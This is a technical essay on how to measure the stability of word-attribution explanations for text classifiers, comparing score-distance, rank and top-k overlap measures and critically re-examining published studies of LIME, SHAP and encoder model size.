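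In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), Yeh and colleagues avoided this by dropping the denominator. Their measure, maximum sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution for any input within a distance *r*:

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert$$

This is finite as long as the scores are. Researchers estimate it by trying random changes. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, adds random noise to the inputs, recomputes the explanation each time and keeps the largest change. It also includes average sensitivity, which uses the mean instead of the maximum. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) argues for the maximum because a single large deviation can matter in high-stakes settings even if the average looks acceptable. But trying more changes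 can raise the maximum and never lower it, so a result from 100 edits isn't comparable with one from 10. Explainer noise also inflates the maximum, for the same reason that it inflates the results of a search.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, tried to solve the scale problem as well. They use the proportional change in each score:

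$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\rVert_p}{\max\left(\left\lVert\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\rVert_p,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and *p* sets the type of distance (2 for Euclidean). The formula above defines relative input stability. Despite the name, a higher value means the explanation is less stable. Relative representation stability replaces the denominator with the proportional change in the network's internal vectors, and relative output stability replaces it with the change in the logits. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, even if the label stays the same. Relative output stability partly adjusts for an edit that lowers the model's confidence from 0.92 to 0.61.

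However, proportional changes work badly for text because many words have scores near zero. In the five-word example, the changes are 5%, 55%, 20%, 20% and 33%, which combine to a Euclidean length of 0.70. If a sixth word's score rose from 0.001 to 0.011, no reader would care, but that 1,000% change would raise the result to about 10. For a word with a score of exactly zero, like "a" in the nap review, the proportional change is undefined. Dividing by the total of all the scores avoids both problems.

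Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures on tabular data about borrowers, defendants and incomes, not on text. SmoothGrad was the most stable explainer on average under the representation and output versions of these measures. Yang and colleagues had ranked it fourth of five using rank correlations on film reviews, though their data, models and edits also differed.

One can also discard inputs for which the output changes too much, instead of dividing by the change. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) count two images as similar only if the logit of the predicted class differs by no more than a set limit, and then average the Euclidean distances between their attributions. They trained a separate image generator for each picture to find such neighbours. For text, one could simply drop every edit that changes the probability by more than, say, 0.02. This makes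 the comparison fairer but doesn't solve the scale problem, since the result is still a distance between scores.

### Comparing the order of the words

Rank measures ignore the scores and use only the order. Spearman's correlation starts from *dᵢ*, the number of places that word *i* moved:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

B and C each moved one place, so ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's tau is the number of word pairs that kept their order minus the number that swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. Five words make ten pairs, and only B and C swapped, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Both measures run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Some papers, such as *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), use "Kendall" for the share of pairs that kept their order. That share is 0.9 in the example, so readers need to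 check which version a paper reports.

Multiplying the scores by ten doesn't affect either measure, but ranks can make a trivial change look important. If B had only fallen from 0.101 to 0.099 while C stayed at 0.100, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.9 and Kendall's tau 0.8. Both measures treat a swap at the bottom of the list the same as a swap at the top. When a text has many words with scores near zero, tiny differences decide their order, so a correlation over the whole list mostly reflects words that hardly affected the prediction.

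Both measures also require the two lists to contain the same words, which LIME's lists often don't after an edit. Burger and colleagues (2023) set four requirements for a measure that compares LIME explanations: it should give more weight to higher ranks, account for the sizes of the scores, handle lists with different words, and handle lists of different lengths. They concluded that only rank-biased overlap met all four. It meets three, but its standard formula uses only the ranks, so it can't distinguish a near-tie from a large difference in scores.

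### Comparing the top of the list

Many users of an explanation look only at the first few words. Let *S* be the set of the top *k* words before the edit and *T* the set after it. The Jaccard overlap is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}$$

For the top two words in the example, *S* contains A and B, *T* contains A and C, and the Jaccard overlap is 1/3. Other researchers divide the number of shared words by *k*, which gives 1/2 for the same sets. The choice of *k* changes the result even more. The Jaccard overlap is 1 for the top word, 1/3 for the top two and 1 for the top three.

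For explainers that sample at random, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, offer some help in choosing *k*. They run the explainer many times on the same input and measure how much the scores of neighbouring words in the ranking overlap. A separation of 0 means that the two sets of scores overlap completely, and 1 means that they don't overlap at all. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages are Δ apart, the separation is

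$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that reruns of the explainer on the original five-word text vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. The separation is then 1.00 between A and B, 0.95 between B and C, 0.75 between C and D, and 0.41 between D and E. With a cut-off of 0.9, one can trust the order of the first three words. But the top three would be a poor choice for a stability test, because C and D can trade places by chance and change which words are in the set. The top two would be safer. Conti and colleagues tested the method on tables of data, where SHAP's rankings were generally more reliable than LIME's.

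Top-*k* overlap can also miss a change of sign. Researchers often rank words by the absolute size of their scores, so a word that goes from 0.20 to −0.20 keeps its rank, even though it now counts against the label. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) uses a stricter measure, signed-set agreement, which is 1 if the two top-*k* sets contain the same words with the same signs and 0 otherwise.

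The flip rate is the share of texts whose top word changes:

$$\text{FR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{top}_1(x_i)\neq\text{top}_1(x'_i)\big]$$

*N* is the number of texts, and the bracket is 1 if the top words differ and 0 if they don't. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, chose the flip rate as their main measure because interfaces commonly emphasise the most important word. If several words tie for first, the leftmost counts as the top word. They also calculate the flip rate for only the texts whose label stayed the same, and the Jaccard overlap of the top five words.

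In their formula, however, top₁ is the word's position in the text, not the word itself. If the formula is taken literally, deleting any word before the top one would count as a flip, because the top word's position would change. Replacing "movie" with "film" in the nap review caused a flip by position but not by word, because the top score moved from the second "great" to the first. The flip rate also counts a swap between two nearly tied words the same as a complete change of explanation.

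Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a compromise between checking only the top word and comparing the whole list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists that share only some of their items, such as the results of two search engines. It compares the top word, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and takes a weighted average of the overlaps:

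$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

Here *A*:*d* and *B*:*d* are the first *d* words of the two lists. The number *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. The first comparison gets half of the weight when *p* = 0.5 and a tenth when *p* = 0.9.

This formula needs a correction for short lists. With *p* = 0.9, two identical lists of five words would score only 0.41, because the rest of the weight is on ranks after the fifth. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) adds a final term that brings the score for identical lists up to 1. In the five-word example, the overlaps are 1, 1/2, 1, 1 and 1, and the corrected formula gives the 0.875 and 0.955 in the table.

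With *p* = 0.5, RBO behaves much like the flip rate. The score is at most 0.5 if the top word changes, because the first overlap is then zero, and at least 0.69 if the top word stays, even if the lists have nothing else in common.

### One experiment with nine measures

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, tested how much the choice of similarity measure matters. In a patient's description of heartburn, their program replaced one "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". LIME's top six words changed from "heartburn, eat, vomit, choking, feel, lot" to "heartburn, choking, puked, eat, like, pain". The similarity of the two explanations was 0.90, 0.75 or 0.10, depending on the measure.

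For the main experiment, they used LIME to explain DistilBERT classifiers on two datasets: tweets labelled for gender bias, averaging 11 words, and descriptions of symptoms, averaging 29. The program searched for word replacements that made the new explanation less similar to the original. It succeeded if the similarity fell below a threshold before the program ran out of permitted edits. They tested nine similarity measures and four thresholds, with 50 examples for each combination. They also wanted to include IMDB film reviews, but that would have taken about 125 days of computation.

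The table gives the percentage of searches that succeeded. A lower threshold requires a bigger change in the explanation. "Weighted" measures give more influence to words with higher LIME scores.

| Measure | Tweets, 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | Symptoms, 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 95 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "Kendall", weighted | 52 | 64 | 74 | 81 | 42 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
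| Spearman's footrule | 14 | 38 | 83 | 100 | 18 | 58 | 92 | 100 |
| Footrule, weighted | 2 | 12 | 43 | 69 | 4 | 28 | 60 | 94 |
| Jaccard | 2 | 24 | 88 | 100 | 6 | 52 | 98 | 100 |
| Jaccard, weighted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 12 | 26 | 40 | 40 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| RBO, *p* = 0.7 | 0 | 7 | 29 | 40 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 28 |

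At the 50% threshold on tweets, 88% of the searches succeeded with Jaccard and 7% with RBO at *p* = 0.9, using the same explainer, model and dataset. With 50 searches per figure, chance could shift a result near 40% by about 14 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap.

The formulas explain several of the patterns. With *p* = 0.5, RBO has the same success rate at 50% as at 60%, because no result can fall between 0.5 and 0.69. At both thresholds, the search succeeds only if it changes the top word. The companion paper by Burger and colleagues supports this. Its successful tweet searches at the 60% threshold ended at an average similarity of 0.40 with RBO, but at 0.55, just below the threshold, with Jaccard. So the 40% success rate measures how often the search found an edit that changed the top word.

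Weighted Jaccard rarely falls far, because a few words have most of the weight. "Heartburn" has more than half of the total weight of the original top six words, and it counts in full as long as it appears anywhere in the new list. RBO with *p* = 0.9 is also hard to lower. Judging by the formula, this is because the top ranks have little weight and the deeper comparisons are always high if the two lists share most of their words. Burger and colleagues suggest instead that it is because the top few words have to change.

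"Spearman" in this experiment means Spearman's footrule, not the correlation. The footrule adds up how many places each word moved. In the five-word example, the total is 2 out of a possible 12, which gives a similarity of 0.83.

Burger and colleagues attribute the near-100% rates for "Kendall" to LIME's random sampling, but their printed formula may be a bigger cause. Kendall's distance should count the pairs of words that swapped order. For lists of equal length, the formula is

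$$\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[A[i]\neq B[i]\big]$$

which counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. In the five-word example, one pair in ten swapped, for a similarity of 0.9, but two positions in five differ, for a similarity of 0.6. The gap can be far larger. If the last word of a ten-word list moves to the front, every position has a different word and the similarity is 0. Yet only 9 of the 45 pairs have swapped, which is a similarity of 0.8.

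The heartburn example suggests that the program counted positions. Its "Kendall" similarity was 0.10, which would normally mean that nine pairs in ten had swapped. But "heartburn" stayed first, and of the three words in both top sixes, only "eat" and "choking" swapped. Only one of the first six positions has the same word in both lists, which fits a very low score. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) also describes the measure as counting dissonant pairs "as ordered by index". If this reading is right, we can't infer anything about the real Kendall's tau from the near-100% rates.

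Noise in the explainer can also make two attributions differ. When Burger and colleagues (2023) changed only the number of samples that LIME took, the explanations were on average 82% similar to the originals for tweets, 84% for symptoms and 72% for film reviews. They therefore regard thresholds near 70% as too close to LIME's own variation in some settings. The effect of noise also depends on the measure: when one word moves, a count of matching positions can fall sharply, while weighted Jaccard barely changes. The experiment also lacked an unedited control, so we can't tell how many of the successes come from the edits.

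Lower similarity thresholds also lead to more damage to the text. In one example, the program brought the similarity below 60% by changing "pain relievers" to "agony relievers". To get it below 30%, the program made seven replacements, and the patient's text then included "I have been assuming headaches for a while now". For tweets at the 50% threshold, successful searches changed 7% of the words with RBO at *p* = 0.5, 22% with Jaccard and 25% with RBO at *p* = 0.9. A measure that is harder to lower therefore leads to worse edits, which makes a change in the explanation weaker evidence of instability.

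### Giving credit for near misses

Plain Jaccard also counts the edit itself as a change in the explanation. Suppose a LIME list has ten words and the tester replaces two of them with synonyms. Even if the synonyms get exactly the old scores, the old and new lists share only eight of twelve distinct words, so the overlap is 0.67. Replacing a third of the list lowers the overlap to 0.5, even if the scores again stay the same.

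Burger and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for synonyms. They matched each replaced word with its substitute and added the similarity of the two words, between 0 and 1, to the number of shared words. If both substitutes in the ten-word example have a similarity of 0.8, the overlap rises from 0.67 to 0.80. They then rescored the successful searches. At the 50% threshold, the success rate for Jaccard fell from 88% to 0% on tweets and from 98% to 8% on symptoms. The rate for the footrule fell from 83% to 2% on tweets and from 92% to 0% on symptoms. The rates for RBO with *p* = 0.5 stayed at 40% on tweets and 24% on symptoms, presumably because the top word usually lost first place to another word in the text rather than to its own substitute.

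So most of the successes with plain Jaccard occurred only because it compares words by their spelling. This doesn't show that LIME is stable, because the researchers rescored edits chosen to lower the unweighted measure, and a search against the new measure might find more damaging ones. The new measure may also give too much credit for synonyms, since it judges synonymy by the similarity of word vectors, which can be high for words that are related but not interchangeable. A simpler solution is to match each substitute to the word it replaced, as in step 5 of the stability test, and then compare their ranks or scores directly.

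Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found a similar problem with images, where plain overlap penalises even a shift of one or two pixels. They therefore count a top pixel as preserved if it lies within a small distance *w* of a top pixel in the other map:

$$\frac{|N_w(S_k)\cap T_k|}{k}$$

*Sₖ* and *Tₖ* are the sets of top *k* pixels before and after the change, and *N_w* adds all the pixels in a square around each one. The experiment added random noise to ImageNet photographs and used several methods to explain a standard classifier. Allowing a distance of three pixels raised the overlap from 0.26 to 0.71 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.38 to 0.79 for simple gradients. For LRP, the overlap rose only from 0.10 to 0.25, so small shifts in position don't account for all of the difference between attributions.

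Some of this increase must come from chance. A distance of three pixels makes a square of 49 pixels around each top pixel. If the squares didn't overlap, 1,000 of them would cover 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a standard 224-by-224 image, and almost any map would match. Real top pixels are usually clustered, so their squares cover much less. Still, the figures would be easier to interpret next to the result for two unrelated maps.

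Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps and report that 70% of the answers agreed with their measure and 30% with plain overlap. But the way they grouped the answers favoured their measure. They counted an answer for plain overlap only if the person preferred the original map to the altered one. They counted an answer for their own measure if the person said that the maps were the same, that both fitted the image, or that the altered map was better.

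Their correction, which allows for small shifts, would not work well for words. An explanation that moves from "not" to "good" has changed completely, even if the two words are next to each other in a review. The correction makes more sense for the pieces of a single word, but the tester has already merged those.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on how people will use the explanation. If an interface highlights one word, the flip rate measures what its users will see, though it helps to also report how often the top two words were nearly tied. If the interface shows a short list of *k* words, the overlap of the top *k* words is more useful, along with a check that their signs agree. RBO suits explanations whose lists contain different words, as LIME's often do. Researchers who use it should state *p*, since *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9 gave success rates of 40% and 7% on the same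 tweets. Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau suit cases where the whole order matters and the tester has matched the words, which is more likely for short texts.

A score distance captures changes that ranks can miss, such as B losing half its score. It works well for comparing different kinds of edit with the same explainer, model and texts. The average distance suits everyday typos, and the maximum suits settings where someone may search for a misleading wording. If the edits differ in size, the local Lipschitz ratio or relative output stability can adjust for this, provided the denominator isn't close to zero.

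Raw score distances are least suitable for comparing models of different sizes or texts of different lengths, because model size and text length can each change the scale of the scores. A finding that larger models are less stable is more convincing if it also holds both after the researcher divides by the total size of the scores and with a rank measure.

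## What did the study that varied both encoder size and text length find?

Mersha and colleagues ran six explainers on five encoder models, from TinyBERT with 14.5 million parameters to DeBERTa-xlarge with about fifty times as many. They used long film reviews and short tweets. With almost every explainer, small edits changed the attributions more when the model was larger. The changes were also usually slightly larger for reviews than for tweets. The study came out in January 2025 and appeared in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* the same year.

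The pattern for model size is very regular, but the meaning of the numbers is much less clear because of how the study measured stability and because the five models differ in more than size.

### The models and the texts

The table gives the models' dimensions, as reported in *TinyBERT* (2019), *BERT* (2018), *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced XLM-R, and Microsoft's *DeBERTa* model card. The hidden size is the length of the vector that represents each token.

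| Model | Parameters | Layers | Hidden size | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 14.5 million | 4 | 312 | about 30,000 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 12 | 768 | about 30,000 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 24 | 1,024 | about 30,000 |
| XLM-R large | 550 million | 24 | 1,024 | 250,000 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 750 million | 48 | 1,024 | about 50,000 |

Mersha and colleagues give a different size for the last model, which their tables call DeBERTa-xlarge. One sentence describes it as "DeBERTa-large (1.5 billion parameters)", but the DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters is a third model, which Microsoft calls DeBERTa V2 xxlarge. The researchers most likely ran DeBERTa-xlarge, which has 750 million parameters, and copied the wrong number. The model is the largest of the five at either size. The order would change only if they had used DeBERTa-large, which has about 400 million parameters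 and is smaller than XLM-R.

The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on two datasets, using 80% of each for training. One has 50,000 IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the other has 31,016 tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. The explainers were LIME, SHAP, LRP, input times gradient, Grad-CAM and a method that scores words by their attention weights.

### The results

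Mersha and colleagues measured stability by the mean average difference (MAD), where lower means more stable. Each cell below gives the figure for reviews, then for tweets.

| Explainer | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.0056 / 0.0043 | 0.0058 / 0.0049 | 0.0061 / 0.0053 | 0.0078 / 0.0060 | 0.0092 / 0.0068 |
| SHAP | 0.0356 / 0.0258 | 0.0387 / 0.0301 | 0.1258 / 0.03662 | 0.1547 / 0.1321 | 0.2139 / 0.1965 |
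| LRP | 0.3214 / 0.3392 | 0.5431 / 0.4895 | 0.7621 / 0.5684 | 0.8549 / 0.6855 | 0.9124 / 0.8215 |
| Input times gradient | 0.1108 / 0.0953 | 0.1546 / 0.1258 | 0.2391 / 0.2011 | 0.2769 / 0.2547 | 0.3012 / 0.2958 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0237 / 0.0189 | 0.0161 / 0.0123 | 0.0273 / 0.0232 | 0.0312 / 0.0259 | 0.0367 / 0.0291 |
| Attention weights | 0.0020 / 0.0014 | 0.0023 / 0.0019 | 0.0056 / 0.0032 | 0.0058 / 0.0041 | 0.0073 / 0.0051 |
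| Integrated Gradients | 0.2108 / 0.0929 | 0.3209 / 0.2716 | 0.3987 / 0.2985 | 0.3288 / 0.3284 | 0.4411 / 0.4388 |

The Integrated Gradients row comes from a March 2025 companion paper, which omits input times gradient and Grad-CAM. Its other four rows match those in the January study to the last digit, so the paper adds one explainer to the same experiment and is not an independent replication.

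In the January study, MAD rises at 46 of the 48 steps from one model to the next larger one. Both exceptions are for Grad-CAM, which was more stable on BERT-base than on TinyBERT. A third exception is Integrated Gradients on reviews, where it was more stable on XLM-R than on BERT-large.

From the smallest model to the largest, MAD on reviews grew by a factor of 6.0 for SHAP, 3.7 for attention weights, 2.8 for LRP and 1.6 for LIME. Attention therefore worsened proportionally more than LRP, although Mersha and colleagues describe attention as highly stable "regardless of model complexity" and single out LRP as unstable for larger models. Attention looks steady only because all its MAD values are small.

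Text length made less difference. For DeBERTa-xlarge, SHAP's MAD was 9% higher on reviews (0.2139) than on tweets (0.1965). Across the January study's 30 pairings of an explainer with a model, MAD was typically about a quarter higher on reviews. It was lower on reviews only for LRP on TinyBERT (0.3214 against 0.3392).

As the models grew, SHAP's explanations became less stable but more like people's. Three machine-learning experts marked and ranked the important words in 100 texts from each dataset, and the researchers scored how well each explainer's ranking matched theirs on a scale from 0 to 1. On reviews, agreement rose from 0.41 for TinyBERT to 0.66 for DeBERTa-xlarge with SHAP, and from 0.88 to 0.97 with LIME, but fell from 0.64 to 0.20 with LRP.

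### BERT-base against BERT-large

BERT-base and BERT-large are the only two of the five models that differ mainly in size. They share a vocabulary, a design and a pretraining method, but BERT-large has twice as many layers, and its layers are wider. MAD was higher for BERT-large, and the table shows by how much.

| Explainer | Increase on reviews | Increase on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5% | 8% |
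| SHAP | 225% | 22% |
| LRP | 40% | 16% |
| Input times gradient | 55% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 70% | 89% |
| Attention weights | 143% | 68% |
| Integrated Gradients | 24% | 10% |

All fourteen figures went up, which supports the size result. But they amount to only two separate comparisons, one per dataset, because all seven explainers were applied to the same two fine-tuned networks on each dataset. If fine-tuning happened to make BERT-large unusually erratic, that could affect the figures for every explainer.

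Mersha and colleagues' table gives a single MAD value for each model, so it doesn't show how much MAD varies between training runs. Chance differences in fine-tuning can change attributions, as Zafar and colleagues found when they retrained the same classifier. Nobody has shown that the *stability* of the attributions varies as much, but it might. Mersha and colleagues planned to train models from several random seeds for another of their measures, so they could have reported the variation in MAD.

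The increases were also inconsistent in size. SHAP's MAD more than tripled on reviews but rose by only a fifth on tweets, and LIME's barely changed on either.

### What else differs between the models

XLM-R is a useful check because it is larger than BERT-large mostly due to its vocabulary. Both models have 24 layers and a hidden size of 1,024. XLM-R covers 100 languages and needs an embedding for each of its 250,000 tokens, which takes 250,000 × 1,024 = 256 million parameters. BERT-large's embeddings take about 31 million. Without embeddings, XLM-R has about 294 million parameters and BERT-large about 309 million, so the part of the network that processes the text is no larger in XLM-R.

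Yet MAD rose from BERT-large to XLM-R for all six explainers in the January study, on both datasets. For LIME on reviews, it rose 28%, compared with 5% from BERT-base to BERT-large. A deeper or wider network can't explain the increase, but the different vocabulary, multilingual pretraining, or chance variation in fine-tuning might. The same cause could also explain some of the other changes between models in the table.

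The smallest and largest models, TinyBERT and DeBERTa-xlarge, differ in training and design as well as fifty-fold in size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. TinyBERT's developers trained it to imitate BERT-base, using every third layer as a target. DeBERTa-xlarge has a different attention mechanism from BERT because it handles a word's content and position separately.

The comparison of text lengths has the same problem. Reviews and tweets also differ in topic, style and spelling. The tweet classifiers had three labels instead of two and about 25,000 training texts instead of 40,000. Because the researchers fine-tuned each model separately for each dataset, different networks processed the reviews and the tweets. Running one classifier on full reviews and on shortened versions of the same reviews would have isolated the effect of length much better.

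### What the formula counts as a change

For each word *k* of the original text, the study calculates

$$d(k)=\big|\phi_k(x)-\text{rel}(k)\,\phi_k(x')\big|$$

where φ*ₖ*(*x*) and φ*ₖ*(*x′*) are the word's scores before and after the edit. According to the text of the paper, rel(*k*) is 1 if the word occurs in both versions and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers average *d*(*k*) over the *K* words of each explanation, and then over all *N* texts:

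$$\text{MAD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d(k)\right)$$

Mersha and colleagues say that rel(*k*) restricts the calculation to words that occur in both versions. The formula doesn't do this. If the edit removes a word, rel(*k*) is 0 and only the second term disappears, so *d*(*k*) equals the word's whole original score. To leave the word out, rel(*k*) would have to multiply the entire difference, and *K* would have to count only the shared words. (The paper's equation for rel(*k*) differs from its description, and gives 1 to every word in the original text. But a removed word has no new score, so a program would probably fill in zero and get the same answer.)

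The made-up scores for "Great movie for a great nap!" show the effect. The second "great" scores 0.14. If we delete it and no other score changes, the attribution of the remaining words is perfectly stable, but the formula gives 0.14/7 = 0.02, which is 40% of the average size of the seven original scores. Replacing "great" with "superb" also gives 0.02, even if "superb" gets the same score "great" had, because the formula leaves out words that are new to the text. Deleting "a", which scores zero, gives 0.

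MAD therefore partly measures how large the scores of the edited words were. If a larger model gives its most important words higher scores, and the edits remove or replace those words, MAD will go up even if the rest of the explanation is stable. The researchers' program may have followed the description instead of the formula, in which case this objection doesn't apply, but we can't tell from the paper alone.

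### Scores on different scales

Mersha and colleagues' ranking of the explainers by stability isn't meaningful, because the explainers' scores are in different units. The paper ranks attention and LIME as the most stable and SHAP and LRP as the least. On DeBERTa-xlarge, the table lists 0.0092 for LIME and 0.9124 for LRP, which would make LIME about a hundred times as stable if the units matched.

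For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers at work, and 24 said that raw values from different explainers are not directly comparable. They said that LIME's scores are the coefficients of a linear model, whereas SHAP's add up to the probability of the predicted class. (Strictly, SHAP's scores add up to the difference between that probability and a baseline, and only when the probability is the output being explained.) To judge whether two explanations disagreed, the data scientists looked at the top words, the order and the signs.

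Rank measures can also reverse part of the study's ranking of attribution methods. Yang and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients preserved the order of words by attribution much better than input times gradient did. By MAD, Integrated Gradients looks less stable than input times gradient in nine of ten cases. The two studies used different edits and mostly different models, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the reversal.

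LIME also ranked first in Yang and colleagues' test, so its low MAD may reflect some real stability. But members of the same research group have since been less positive about it. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, write that SHAP and LIME "often generate inconsistent attributions" for deep, non-linear models. They cite earlier work for this claim and use it to argue for their own new explainer. The claim is still hard to reconcile with the January study's description of LIME as stable even on complex models.

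We can't fix the table by converting its figures into proportional changes, because the paper doesn't report the average size of the scores. A rough check seems possible only for attention weights, which normally sum to 1 over a text. In a 200-word review, an average change of 0.0073 per word, the figure for DeBERTa-xlarge, adds up to 1.46. The largest possible total is 2, which would mean that all the attention had moved to other words. The edits would therefore have shifted 73% of the attention, even though this explainer had the best stability score. The same calculation gives 4% for a 15-word tweet.

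A small edit is unlikely to move 73% of a model's attention, so perhaps the researchers cut the reviews short, rescaled the weights, or averaged over fewer words than the text contains. But if the calculation is roughly right, text length has a very large effect on attention. The effect is hard to see in the raw figures, 0.0073 and 0.0051, because attention weights shrink as texts get longer. The correction would be different for explainers whose scores don't shrink this way. I therefore wouldn't conclude from this study that model size matters more than text length.

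### What the paper leaves out

Mersha and colleagues describe typical edits, such as masking a word, replacing it with a synonym or removing it, along with other changes to "words with high or low salience scores". They don't say which edits they used, how many words they changed in each text, or how many texts they averaged over.

The missing details could change the result. Atmakuri and colleagues' experiment suggests that editing high-scoring words can make an explainer look much less stable than editing low-scoring ones, so the result depends on the mix of words edited.

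Choosing which words to edit by their scores also means that the edits differ between models. Suppose the top-scoring word is "great" for BERT-base and "nap" for BERT-large. If the program edits the top-scoring word, the two models receive different edited texts, so they are no longer compared on the same change. The same applies to two explainers on one model.

The meaning of the text-length result depends on how many words the researchers edited. If they edited one word per text, they changed a much smaller share of a review than of a tweet, so the slightly higher MAD on reviews is surprising and suggests that explanations of long texts are considerably less stable. If they edited a fixed share of the words, the reviews had many more edits, and their higher MAD is less surprising.

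The paper also doesn't mention discarding texts whose predicted label changed, or rerunning LIME and SHAP on unedited texts to measure how much their explanations vary between runs. It gives no error bars, so we can't tell whether a small increase like LIME's, from 0.0058 to 0.0061, is more than chance.

Some of the printed numbers are also doubtful. SHAP's MAD for BERT-large on tweets is printed as 0.03662, with five decimal places where every other entry has four. It may be 0.0366 with an extra digit. But the paper's table of consistency scores has a similar entry, 0.09324, which appears in the text as 0.9324. If the stability table contains the same error, the correct figure is 0.3662, and BERT-large has by far the least stable SHAP explanations of any model on tweets. The companion paper repeats both entries.

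Another table combines the study's four measures into one score, and it contains clear errors. For LRP with BERT-large on reviews, the paper's formula gives 0.554, but the table lists 0.7329. SHAP's combined scores for the four smaller models are identical on reviews and tweets, although the underlying measures differ. These errors don't affect MAD itself, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

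### How much of the size result survives

A few misprints could not produce the overall pattern. If MAD were unrelated to size, the chance of five models falling exactly in size order would be 1 in 120 for any one explainer. Five of the six explainers in the January study show that order on both datasets, if SHAP's odd entry is read as 0.0366. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share the same networks, but something about these models is associated with a higher MAD.

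If the larger models produce larger logits, that alone could explain much of the rise in MAD for explainers whose scores grow with the logits, such as input times gradient. It can't explain the rise for attention weights, which don't depend on the size of the output. If the weights sum to 1, changing every weight by 10% gives the same MAD for BERT-base and BERT-large on the same text, however each model spreads its attention. Yet with attention weights, MAD was 143% higher for BERT-large on reviews and 68% higher on tweets.

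This is the study's best evidence that size affects more than the scale of the scores. But if BERT-large concentrates its attention on fewer words, and the edits removed those words, the measured change would be larger for that reason alone. In most of the study's tests, attention weights also agreed with people less than any other explainer did.

The study shows a consistent direction across very different explainers, but it doesn't show whether larger encoders reorder the words after an edit or only change their scores by larger amounts. Mersha and colleagues could probably find out without running any new explanations, because they already ranked the words to measure agreement with people. Comparing those rankings before and after each edit would give a rank measure of stability for all five models.

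## Why might a larger encoder give less stable attributions?

Mersha and colleagues found that small edits usually changed attributions more in larger encoders, but their results don't show why. There are five plausible causes. A larger model's output may curve more sharply, its extra layers may make its gradients noisier, and errors in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) may build up across those layers. A larger model may also produce larger logits, which would magnify every difference between scores, or its predictions may be so confident that removing a word hardly changes its output.

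The evidence for these five causes comes from image classifiers, untrained networks and individual language models. None of the experiments measured any of the causes across text encoders of different sizes, so the evidence for each is indirect. Size alone probably doesn't cause instability, since Zhang and colleagues found that larger decoders were more stable.

### Sharper curvature

A gradient attribution measures the slope of the model's output at one point, and the slope at a nearby point may be quite different. Let *f* be the output, *x* the embeddings of all the tokens joined into one long vector, and δ the change that an edit makes to *x*. The Hessian, *H*, is the table of second derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the gradient for number *i* changes as number *j* changes. Adding up these changes along the straight line from *x* to *x* + δ gives

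$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)=\int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt\approx H(x)\,\delta$$

Ghorbani and colleagues use the approximation on the right to explain why saliency maps are fragile. In a linear model the Hessian is zero, so the gradient never changes. The approximation may be poor for text, because replacing a word changes its embedding by a large amount. The integral is still exact if the output is smooth.

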